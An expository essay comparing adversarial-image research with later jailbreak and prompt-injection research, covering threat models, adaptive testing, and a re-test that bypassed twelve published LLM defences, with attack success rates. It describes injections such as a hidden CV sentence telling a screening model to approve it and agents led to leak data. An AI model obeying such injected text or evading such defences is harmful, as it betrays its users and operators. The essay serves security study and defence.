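# What jailbreak and prompt injection research learned from adversarial examples

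## Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. The term comes from image recognition, where Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used it in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* for photographs that a neural network misclassified after they had been altered so slightly that a person could hardly see the change. After 2022, many researchers in the field turned to two kinds of attack on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a language model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that an application's model reads, so that the model acts against the intent of its user or of its operator, the organisation that runs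 the application.

Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injections are all inputs that someone designs to make a model go wrong. How far the lessons from adversarial examples apply to the other two depends on who the attacker is, who is harmed, what the attacker may change, and how a tester can tell that the attack worked.

### The panda and the perturbation bound

The best-known adversarial image comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), in which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda. According to the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018), the network labeled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The two pictures look the same to the eye, and the pattern changed each number in the image by roughly the smallest step that an 8-bit picture file can record.

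Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the way many small changes add up. A network receives a picture as a long list of numbers, about three thousand even for a thumbnail. In a linear model, the simplest kind, the output is a weighted sum of those numbers. If there are *n* numbers, the weights have average size *m*, and every number shifts by a small amount ε in whichever direction does harm, the sum moves by ε*mn*. This total grows with *n*, so in a picture with enough pixels, changes too small to notice can have a large effect on the output. Neural networks are not linear, but on this account they behave linearly enough to have the same problem. In 2026, theorists were still studying how general the weakness is, in work such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

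Researchers who study such images nearly always impose a perturbation bound, a limit on how far the attacker may change the input. Usually it is a mathematical distance between the original and the altered image, and the most common distance is simply the largest change to any one number. An 8-bit colour picture stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A bound of 8/255 per pixel lets the attacker move each of them by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so that a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard of image defences around this number. They use 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of very small pictures, and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. An attack on an image *x* with correct label *y* succeeds if the attacker finds a change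 δ such that

$$\arg\max_c f(x+\delta)_c \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon,$$

where *f* gives a score to each category *c*, the network picks the category with the highest score, and ε is the bound.

The bound keeps the correct label fixed. Without it, an attacker could repaint the panda as a gibbon, and "gibbon" would then be the correct label. Within 8/255, the image still shows a panda, so any other label is an error. This lets researchers define robust accuracy as the share of test images that a model labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the bound. They usually can't compute that share exactly, so they run the best attacks they have and count the images the model still labels correctly. If those attacks are weak, the defence looks better than it is.

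Real attackers seldom keep to such a limit. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) acknowledges this, but argues that a model that fails under a tight bound will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't require a bound either. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) points out that an input is adversarial because an adversary supplied it, and that much of the literature had narrowed the idea to small changes in images. Under the broader definition, jailbreaks and prompt injections are also adversarial examples.

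### One input, several authors

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A developer building an application on the model must put everything the model needs into that sequence. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write the input as ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩. Here *s* is the system prompt, where the developer states the application's purpose and how the model should behave; *u* is the user's message; and *d* is outside data, such as web pages, emails, retrieved documents and the output of other programs. The model should follow *s* and *u*, and treat *d* only as material to work on.

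Applications vulnerable to prompt injection give the model the developer's instructions and outside data as one text. The software developer Simon Willison describes them as "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input". *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a tool for recruiters. The developer tells the model to score each CV against the requirements of a job, and the tool then adds the CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, the model may do so. A well-built database program keeps commands and data apart, so that nothing in the data can run as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts what comes next from all the text so far.

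Developers try to train models to make this distinction. OpenAI assigns each instruction an authority level, and when instructions from the company, the developer and the user conflict, its models should follow the one with more authority. Damianakis and Psounis compared documents that set out such rules at several companies and found broadly similar rankings. The model maker's hard rules come first, followed by instructions from the platform, the developer and then the user, while web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. The ranking describes how models should behave, but, as David C stresses, current models do not enforce it as a security boundary.

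### Who attacks whom

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish jailbreaks from prompt injections by whose intent the attacker defies. In a jailbreak, the user works against the developer, for example by trying to get instructions for making a weapon from a model the developer has trained to refuse. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) remarks that in many jailbreaks it is unclear who the victim is. The developer's rules have failed, but if the answer is useful enough to harm anyone, that person is outside the conversation.

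In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by leaving text where an application will pick it up. The attacker needs no account with the application and no contact with the victim. The risk is greatest with agents, which are models that can act through tools such as a browser or an email account. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that an agent fetches web pages, emails and documents on its own, so the user may never see the malicious text. The attack can leak private data, delete files or send messages in the user's name, all familiar harms in computer security.

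Direct prompt injection lies between these cases, and is where the terms get confused. The user types instructions that override the developer's, for example to make a shop's support chatbot recommend a competitor, so the victim is the operator. Willison (2024) complained that people kept writing "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Under a workable test from Damianakis and Psounis, a jailbreak attacks the model's safety training, while an injection attacks the trusted instructions of an application or its user. Some attacks do both, but making the chatbot recommend a competitor breaks no safety rule, and a jailbreak sent to a model with no system prompt has no application to subvert.

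OpenAI emphasizes that the problems all involve a model following the wrong instruction. This framing makes sense for a company that wants one training method to help with all of them. But it hides too much for judging research by the standards of computer security, because a security analysis starts from an attacker who wants something and a victim who stands to lose it. Indirect prompt injection has both, while jailbreaks have a clear attacker but a less clear victim.

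The limits on the input differ as well. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang et al., 2025) explains why nobody has applied the perturbation bound to jailbreaks. The correct label for an image depends on the image, so an attacker has to stay close to the original to show that the model made an error. A language model should withhold instructions for a bomb whatever the prompt looks like, so a jailbreak has no original to stay close to and can use any text. Damianakis and Psounis calculate that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens yields about 10^250 different sequences of fifty tokens. Prompt injections can also use any wording, but an indirect attacker controls only the outside text and can't change the developer's or the user's words.

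Testers then have to decide whether the attack worked. For an image, a program compares two labels. Testers can often judge an injection by checking a fact, such as whether the agent sent the email the attacker wanted. A jailbreak produces prose, so a person, a rule or another model has to judge whether it is harmful. Rando and colleagues report that many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even when its content is harmless.

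| | Image adversarial example | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone able to alter the image; many studies name nobody in particular | The user | A third party who writes text that the application will read |
| Victim | Whoever relies on the label | The developer, whose rules fail; sometimes people outside the conversation | The user, sometimes the operator |
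| Limits on the input | A perturbation bound, often 8/255 per pixel | Usually none | Usually none on wording, but the attacker controls only the outside text |
| Test of success | The label is wrong and the change is within the bound | A judge finds the response harmful | The attacker's intended action took place; in some tests a judge decides |

### The vocabulary of testing

A threat model states who the attacker is, what they want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. Carlini and colleagues insist on one because a security claim without it is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since every defence fails against an attacker who can rewrite the model. For example, *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who sends a single prompt, sees a single reply and has no access to the model's internals.

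An attacker with white-box access has the model itself, including its parameters and internal states, as does anyone who downloads a model with published weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, like a customer using a chatbot on a website. Some services fall in between because they also reveal the probabilities behind each output. Image researchers mostly test with white-box access. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that this permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate picture of a defence. A defence that holds under white-box access also holds under black-box access, but the reverse isn't necessarily true.

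In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of a particular defence to try to defeat it. For example, if a filter blocks a list of known phrases, an attacker who knows about the list will avoid them. A static test set is a fixed list of known attacks that researchers reuse to test new defences. Maple and colleagues built a benchmark of this kind by transforming 264 harmful requests with twelve known jailbreak techniques, and they tested eight models on the results. A fixed list takes little effort to use and lets a tester compare models on equal terms, but it cannot show how a defence would fare against an attacker who had studied it. Maple and colleagues keep their attacks secret because a developer could otherwise train a model to recognise the list, and the model would score well without being any more robust.

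Attack success rate is the share of attempted goals or attacks that a test counts as successful. In two public contests whose entries Damianakis and Psounis collected, about 2% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. Whether 2% is reassuring depends on how many tries an attacker gets and what would have happened without an attack. In tests by Maple and colleagues, models gave unsafe responses to 11.08% of the harmful requests in plain form and to 18.65% after jailbreak techniques were applied, so the rate without an attack was more than half the rate with one.

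Two more terms are used mainly for language models. A universal jailbreak is a single prompt or method that works on most harmful requests in a subject area, such as chemical weapons, so the attacker doesn't need a new one for each question. Red teaming means testing a system by having people or programs try to make it fail. For example, Nasr and colleagues ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked language model defences.

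### The question and three answers

By 2018, attacks had broken many of the proposed defences against adversarial images. Gilmer and colleagues, who worked in the field themselves, wrote that year that papers on defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" with no connection to a specific security concern. Computer security researchers usually state who the attacker is, examine the whole system and not only one component, and ask what resources an attack would take. Did research on jailbreaks and prompt injection after 2022 adopt these habits, or did it repeat the earlier pattern with text instead of images? The answer may also depend on the venue, since some of this research appears at security conferences such as IEEE S&P, USENIX Security and ACM CCS, and some at machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR.

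Nasr and colleagues hold that most language model defences were tested only on static test sets or against weak, generic attacks, and that researchers had forgotten what a decade of broken image defences should have taught them. Rando and colleagues think the new problems are too loosely defined to measure progress on, whereas the toy problem of image perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel at least had a definite answer. A third view is that prompt injection research brought security thinking back, because it deals with an attacker who wants something from a particular victim, and because it has led people such as David C to rely less on the model's resistance and more on limits on what the surrounding application can do.

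## What adversarial example research taught by 2022

Research on adversarial examples has two starting points, both from 2013, and only one of them had to do with security. Szegedy and colleagues wanted to understand how neural networks represent images. It seemed natural to assume that a network that recognises a photograph will also recognise an almost identical copy. To test this, they looked for the smallest change *r* that would make a network give an image *x* a particular wrong label *l*:

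$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Here *f* returns the network's label, and the last condition keeps each of the *m* pixel values within its normal range. For every image they tried, they found a tiny change that fooled the network. Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, the network was still right about half the time when noise made the digits hardly readable, but it got none of the adversarial versions right. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with different designs or training data.

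The other starting point was malware. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues asked how well a detector of malicious PDF files would hold up against an attacker who alters the files to evade it. They found evasion easy. Their attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, a limit meant to keep the malicious file working rather than to hide the changes from people. According to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade the simplest detector. This line of work was already several years old, and *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it back to attacks on learning systems that came before deep learning. But Gilmer and colleagues observe that most researchers who built defences for images worked with little connection to it.

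### Why one game became standard

Most of those researchers assumed the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image from the test set, may change it within a perturbation bound, and succeeds if the model misclassifies it. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that used these rules, many without clearly stating them.

The game had real advantages. It takes one line to state, and nobody has to look at the altered images to decide what they show, because anything close enough to a panda counts as a panda. It also turns the attack into a calculation. Carlini and colleagues write the quantity that a tester wants to know as

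$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\, \mathcal{D}(x,x') < \varepsilon} L\big(f(x'), y\big)\right]$$

For each image *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker picks the altered version *x′* that makes the model's error *L* as large as possible while staying within distance ε, and the tester then averages the error over all the images. Researchers already had good tools for this kind of problem, since training a network means adjusting numbers to make an error smaller. They tested every defence on the same images with the same ε, so anyone could compare defences by a single number. Gilmer and colleagues, who include Ian Goodfellow, report that Goodfellow and his co-authors meant the game as a toy problem in 2014. They chose it because evaluation would be easy, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems.

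Evaluation turned out to be the hard part, because testers can only approximate that maximum, and random sampling approximates it poorly. Carlini and colleagues describe a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but an attacker will search for it deliberately. A defender has to show that no attack works, since a single successful one is enough to defeat the defense.

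### Defences that failed the second test

The usual attack on an image model follows the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attack alters the image in many small steps, each in the direction that raises the error fastest. If a defence makes the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness or an operation that has no gradient, the attack fails. But images that fool the model still exist, and a different search may find them.

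Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from the 2018 ICLR conference and found that seven worked mainly by spoiling the gradient, some of them unintentionally. They circumvented six of the seven completely and the other partly, within the threat model each paper had set. Without the additional training that some of the papers combined with them, four of the defences fell to 0% accuracy under attack, and two more fell to 5% and 9%. The seventh kept 55%, on handwritten digits, though Athalye and colleagues thought its underlying principle offered no protection and that their attack had fallen short only in practice.

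The two defences that did not depend on spoiled gradients both used adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked images. The better known one, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks with a bound of about 8/255, roughly as they had claimed.

Some of the weak tests had produced results that showed something was wrong. If a black-box attack does better than a white-box one, the white-box attack is flawed. An attack with no perturbation bound should always succeed, so if it fails, it is flawed too. Gilmer and colleagues found results of this kind in several other papers, and counted 18 defences that three re-testing papers, including the one by Athalye and colleagues, had shown to be weaker than claimed.

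In 2019 Carlini and colleagues published guidelines meant to stop this. They mainly called for adaptive attacks, in which whoever proposes a defence asks what could defeat it and then tries that. They argued that a reader learns very little from existing attacks run with default settings, because their designers tuned them against older defences.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then picked thirteen recent defences from the main machine learning conferences, almost all of which had already been tested with adaptive attacks, and circumvented every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result can't be generalised to the whole literature, but they say they dropped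 none after seeing the results.

Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original papers, so the original testers already had the tools they needed. Many of them had borrowed an attack adapted to an earlier defence without working out how to change it for their own. Others had set the attack to maximise a quantity that didn't correspond to fooling the model, so even a perfect search would have failed to find the adversarial examples.

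Carlini's (2020) blog post about the same project, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, was more pessimistic than the paper. The defences had failed in much the same way as the 2018 ones, even some whose inventors had argued at length that they were not merely masking the gradient. Carlini attributed this partly to incentives, since someone who spends six months on a defence and then breaks it has nothing to publish. I think this incentive problem is the most general finding of the period because it isn't specific to images.

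Tramèr and colleagues also concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. That now looks less certain. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) had language models try to break published image defences on their own. The models cut one defence's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.2% but failed against some others.

### Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 since 2018

Adversarial training remained effective when re-tested, and most of the measurable progress since then has come from doing more of it. On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, where attacks can change each pixel value by up to 8/255, an ordinary network labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly and 0% of the attacked ones.

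| Year | Best new entry: accuracy on unaltered images | Best new entry: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 22 points between 2018 and 2020 and by about 8 over the next four years. The 2024 entry still ranked first in April 2026. Its developers trained it on 300 million additional synthetic images, even though the pictures were only thumbnail-sized.

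These numbers are more trustworthy than the ones from 2018 because every model faces the same strong set of attacks, AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks that do better. One 2021 defence scored 71.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it well ahead of other defences at the time, but its score fell to 64.20% after someone added a stronger attack.

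The realistic ceiling is probably below 100%. Bartoldson and colleagues, who built the top entry, showed people the 2,629 attacked images that their model got wrong (*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, 2024). People did about 25% worse on these than on the unaltered versions. Assuming they would have got all the other images right, their overall score would be about 90%, close to the limit the researchers had predicted from how robustness grows with computing power and data. The study was small, with three people and GPT-4, but it suggests that changes within the 8/255 bound can make some of these tiny images hard for people to recognize too, in which case the bound doesn't always preserve the correct label.

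### A game without an attacker

All of this concerns whether researchers measured robustness correctly. Gilmer and colleagues made a separate criticism that would hold even if every measurement were perfect. They argued that hardly anyone with a reason to attack a real system would follow the rules these studies set for attackers.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) sorted attackers by their goals, their knowledge, whether they move before or after the defender, and above all which inputs they may submit. It distinguished five cases of allowed inputs and looked for a real product or service to match each.

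| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, with changes that no person could detect | None found |
| A given input, with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past a face recognition camera while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a certain payload | Spam or malware |
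| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The boxing match is an example of how much changes once there is an attacker. Someone wants to stream the fight to people who haven't paid, and a platform runs a model that compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast. The pirate needs the model to give any answer other than "match". They have to start from the broadcast of this fight, because that is what the audience wants to see. But they can change the picture a great deal, because viewers want the stream to stay up and will put up with a cropped image, a large border or a film of somebody's television screen. Pirates were already using such methods.

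A perturbation bound does not cover changes such as shifting or cropping an image. Shifting a picture by a single pixel is hardly noticeable to a viewer, but it usually counts as a large change under the distances that researchers use. A detector that withstands every perturbation within 8/255 could therefore miss a pirated image that has been cropped. Gilmer and colleagues tested a similar change on the best defence then available for handwritten digits. Its accuracy fell to 0% when they altered only the background and left the digit unchanged.

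Papers that did mention a real threat often used the example of an attacker subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues responded with a photograph of a stop sign that had been knocked over. Knocking over a sign takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, and self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

Their other test assumed an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. Many defences made this attack easier because they lowered accuracy on such images. That loss of accuracy has since shrunk but not disappeared. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended ones of the same design and found the robust models 4.8 to 7.8 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

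Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors here, and the paper prints his objection. He argued that, for security, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily and repeat them. He would choose between models by estimating how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, a defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from the kind of attacker it was built for. His approach seems better, although it needs an estimate that few defence papers offered.

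### What attackers did instead

Gilmer and colleagues argued mostly from plausible scenarios. Four years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) used data from companies, some of whose employees co-wrote the paper.

The first case is Facebook's anti-spam system, in which the model that looks at content is the last of four layers. The first layer tries to detect automated activity, which rules out many attacks that depend on sending thousands of queries. The second looks for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for behaviour unlike that of ordinary users. A typical research paper describes a single model that blocks a post or lets it through, and an attacker who can keep trying and watch the result. A spammer on Facebook usually can't tell which layer blocked them, and the response may be a delay or a puzzle instead of a clear refusal.

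The second case is a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 it marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues went through about 4,600 of these until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks were old and easy: 23 pages had a blurred logo, 20 had cropped images, and 16 left out the company's name. They found no sign that the attackers had computed gradients, though they admit that nobody can rule it out from the page alone.

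The most successful attacks are also the least likely to appear in the sample, because a page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident score and never reached the analysts. The study shows that simple tricks work but leaves open whether anyone was using more sophisticated ones. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still cited Apruzzese and colleagues to say that there was no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients for evasion.

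The third case shows that the number of queries, which researchers commonly use to measure an attack's cost, is a poor guide to what the attack would cost someone who has to pay for expertise. In a 2021 contest, participants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors, and four teams succeeded with all ten. The winners used the fewest queries, 320, against 608 for the third-placed entrant and 9,982 for the fourth. But the winners were two specialists who finished on day 42, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished by day 12. The winners had deliberately held back to see how others did, so 42 days overstates their work. The fourth team's queries were automated and probably took little human effort.

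Apruzzese and colleagues then checked whether researchers were paying attention to such things. In the 2019 to 2021 proceedings of four leading security conferences, they found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning or defences against them. Of these, 63% ran their experiments on images, and 5% dealt with malware, phishing or intrusion detection. Only 20% experimented on a real system, and 27% did not mention cost. In slides for a February 2023 talk, they added that just three papers gave a cost in dollars and none counted human effort. They say that each paper may be sound by itself, but they object to what the papers leave out when taken together.

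### The case for the toy problem

Carlini and colleagues accepted much of this criticism in their guidelines, which Goodfellow also co-wrote. They still argued that passing the bounded game is necessary for security, since a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer constraints.

The condition is only "almost" necessary because the argument depends on the realistic attacker being able to do everything the toy attacker can. The boxing pirate has far more freedom to change the picture, but may know nothing about the model's internals and may lose their account after a few attempts. A model that fails the white-box test could therefore remain effective for years behind Facebook's other three layers. The condition is necessary for a model that has to withstand a knowledgeable attacker by itself, but less clearly necessary for a system that includes other defenses.

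A better defence, to my mind the strongest, is that the game made claims precise enough to be wrong.

Athalye and colleagues could refute seven defences because each had stated a bound on the attacker's changes to the input and an accuracy within that bound. Vaguer claims of security would have been much harder to test. Carlini and colleagues also mention reasons to study adversarial examples that have nothing to do with attackers, such as finding the worst case that a system might meet by chance and measuring how far machine vision still differs from human vision.

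This contrasts with the hope that Goodfellow and his co-authors began with. By 2018 the best solutions came from training directly against the bounded attack, and Gilmer and colleagues saw little sign that these helped against other kinds of change. In his 2022 slides, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini compared the field with image generation, which had gone from crude pictures to convincing photographs in eight years while defences had barely improved. He thought researchers had become good at evaluating defences, at least when they tried hard. But on the practical side, he asked, "Who even is the adversary here?", and called for more work on attacks and defences for systems that people use.

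### Four lessons

By the end of 2022, researchers had learned, mostly from their own mistakes, that security claims about a model should be based on a plausible attacker and adaptive tests, account for the resources an attack requires, and cover the whole system. These lessons were in print just as defences for language models began to appear.

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers to support a threat model with at least one real system that somebody would have reason to attack under its rules. They praise work by Sculley, Wachman and Brodley on spammers who misspelled telltale words to get past filters. The filter developed in that work still made mistakes in the worst case, but it countered a tactic spammers were using at the time.

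Adaptive testing assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. Carlini and colleagues take this assumption from cryptography, where the method is public and only the key is secret. A defence may also include a secret, as long as the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't work it out by querying the system. Apruzzese and colleagues see more value in defences against attackers with limited knowledge, because companies mostly face such attackers. The two positions are partly compatible, since an attacker may understand a defence thoroughly and still have only a few hundred attempts and a small budget.

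Apruzzese and colleagues propose comparing what an attack would bring in with what it would take, including people's time and expertise, to get an idea of how likely the attack is. The defender can then weigh the likely damage against the cost of a countermeasure, and may reasonably decide to do nothing.

Examining the whole system means stating what the attacker knows and can do at every stage, including before and after the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe an attack by Xiao and colleagues on the software that resizes images before they reach a model. The resizing changed what the picture showed, and the model labelled the new picture correctly, so a test of the model alone would have recorded no error.

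## The view that language model research repeated the old mistakes

By 2020, nearly everyone who proposed an image defence also tried to break it with an adaptive attack. Critics say that researchers stopped doing this when they turned to language models, and published defences that looked strong only because nobody had tried hard enough to defeat them. Some of these critics had spent years breaking image defences, and they made this criticism before there was much evidence for or against it. In 2025 several of them tested twelve language model defences.

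### An image-era attack for chatbots

Until the middle of 2023, people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. A program could alter an image to fool a network by following the gradient, but this is harder with words, which can't change by tiny amounts. Some teams had reported that automatic searches could not reliably break a chatbot. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) described one that could in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They ran it on small open models, whose internals they could inspect, and found that the resulting text also worked on commercial chatbots, much as altered images had often fooled networks the attacker had never seen. When they tried several such texts for each request, GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 86.6% of their test requests and GPT-4 to nearly half.

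Zou and colleagues presented their work as a continuation of research on adversarial examples, whose history made them pessimistic about defences. They wrote that hardly anyone used even the best image defences in practice, because these were slow, made models less accurate and covered only a narrow class of attacks. They expected little from filters that screen prompts for signs of an attack, since such filters had always failed for images. On the project's web page, they added that the weakness might be unavoidable in deep learning.

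But their own attack worked less often on newer models, and very rarely on Claude 2. They suspected this was partly because they had developed the attack on a model trained on ChatGPT's answers, which would make it fit OpenAI's models best.

They also released their code, and people who designed defences began to use the attack as a test. Nasr and colleagues, two of whom had helped to develop the attack, think it is a poor test. It needs about 256,000 queries to produce one short piece of text, its results are unreliable, and designers usually run it without adapting it to their defence. A defence can therefore pass because the attack is weak.

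### Warnings in 2023 and 2024

About a month after the attack appeared, Kumar and colleagues proposed a defence with a mathematical guarantee. In their system, a second model checks every substring of a prompt for harmful instructions, and the chatbot refuses if it finds one. Whatever the attacker adds to a harmful request, the original request is still one of the substrings, so the system should detect these attacks at least as well as the second model detects plain harmful requests.

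Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, noticed that the guarantee assumes the second model will recognise the request as harmful. A real attacker can also choose the wording of the request. Once they allowed for this, they got past the defence with less than a day's work. One example is enough to refute a guarantee, but theirs can't show how often the defence would fail, because they tested only that example and did so without the original code, which was not yet online.

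Schwinn and colleagues took this as a sign that the "faulty defense evaluations" of earlier research on image models were about to return. They asked researchers to state which part of the input the attacker controls, how many tokens the attacker may change, what system prompt is used and what counts as success. They also warned that a defence tested under narrow rules is likely to fail under looser ones. They were more lenient about static test sets than later critics. They thought small shared lists of harmful requests would overstate robustness somewhat, but recommended them for now because attacks on text were still so inefficient that a complicated test would probably go wrong.

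Carlini took the warning to people who work on AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, given on July 21, 2024 (*Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024), he showed how easily work on images still went wrong. His example was a defence that had appeared that year at IEEE S&P. Its designers' own attack raised the model's accuracy from 92% to almost 100%, although an attack is supposed to lower it. Carlini changed one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%.

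By Carlini's count, researchers had written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial images, and he thought they had made little progress. Yet image defences were easier to test, and he could find out within two days whether one worked. He didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model, so he expected a repeat of what had happened with images, "but worse". An audience member asked whether text might be easier to defend, since there are far fewer possible inputs. Carlini agreed that it might be, but worried that nobody would be able to tell whether a defence had succeeded.

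### Twelve defences tested again

Nasr, Carlini, Tramèr and eleven colleagues released their paper in October 2025, and it was later accepted at USENIX Security 2026. They chose twelve well-known defences of four types.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks parts of the input to help the model stick to the user's task, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, and RPO adds a protective instruction automatically tuned against known jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign instead train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, separate models that try to detect malicious text.

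Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the outside text and asks it to repeat a secret word. If the model fails, the text probably contains instructions that distracted it. MELON runs an agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless dummy request the second time. If the agent takes the same action both times, the outside text must have prompted it, since the user's request was missing from the second run.

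The attackers used no fundamentally new technique. They had three kinds of automated attack, each of which tries an input and revises it based on the defended system's response. For each defence, they chose whatever seemed most likely to work. They checked the successes by hand because automated judges proved unreliable. For jailbreaks they used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Most of the injection tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which an agent handles messages, files and travel bookings, and some of the text it reads contains an attacker's instructions. The AgentDojo figures in the table are for agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for Meta-SecAlign, which is itself a model.

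| Type | Defence | Tested against | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting | Prompt injection | 99% |
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt injection | 95% |
| Prompting | RPO | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Training | StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Training | Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |
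| Filter | Protect AI | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Filter | PromptGuard | Prompt injection | 94% |
| Filter | PIGuard | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Filter | Model Armor | Prompt injection | 90% |
| Secret knowledge | Data Sentinel | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| Secret knowledge | MELON | Prompt injection | 89% |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. AgentDojo's built-in attacks, a static test set, succeeded against Meta-SecAlign only 2% of the time, for example. Secrecy protected MELON less than its designers had hoped. On another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about MELON and 95% of the time when the attacker knew everything about it.

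PIGuard held up best of the filters, but with it Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its users' tasks, compared with 74% without a defence. GPT-5 Mini was the other exception. With no added defence, the static attack never succeeded against it, and the adaptive search succeeded in 75% of cases. The search's success rate was 56% with Model Armor, 49% with PIGuard and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger attack budget would have broken GPT-5 Mini too. They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. This fits the results for Gemini, where the search succeeded in 99% of cases with Spotlighting and 100% without, but not those for GPT-5 Mini, where the success rate was 28 points lower with Spotlighting. Results varied a lot between runs, so that difference may be partly luck.

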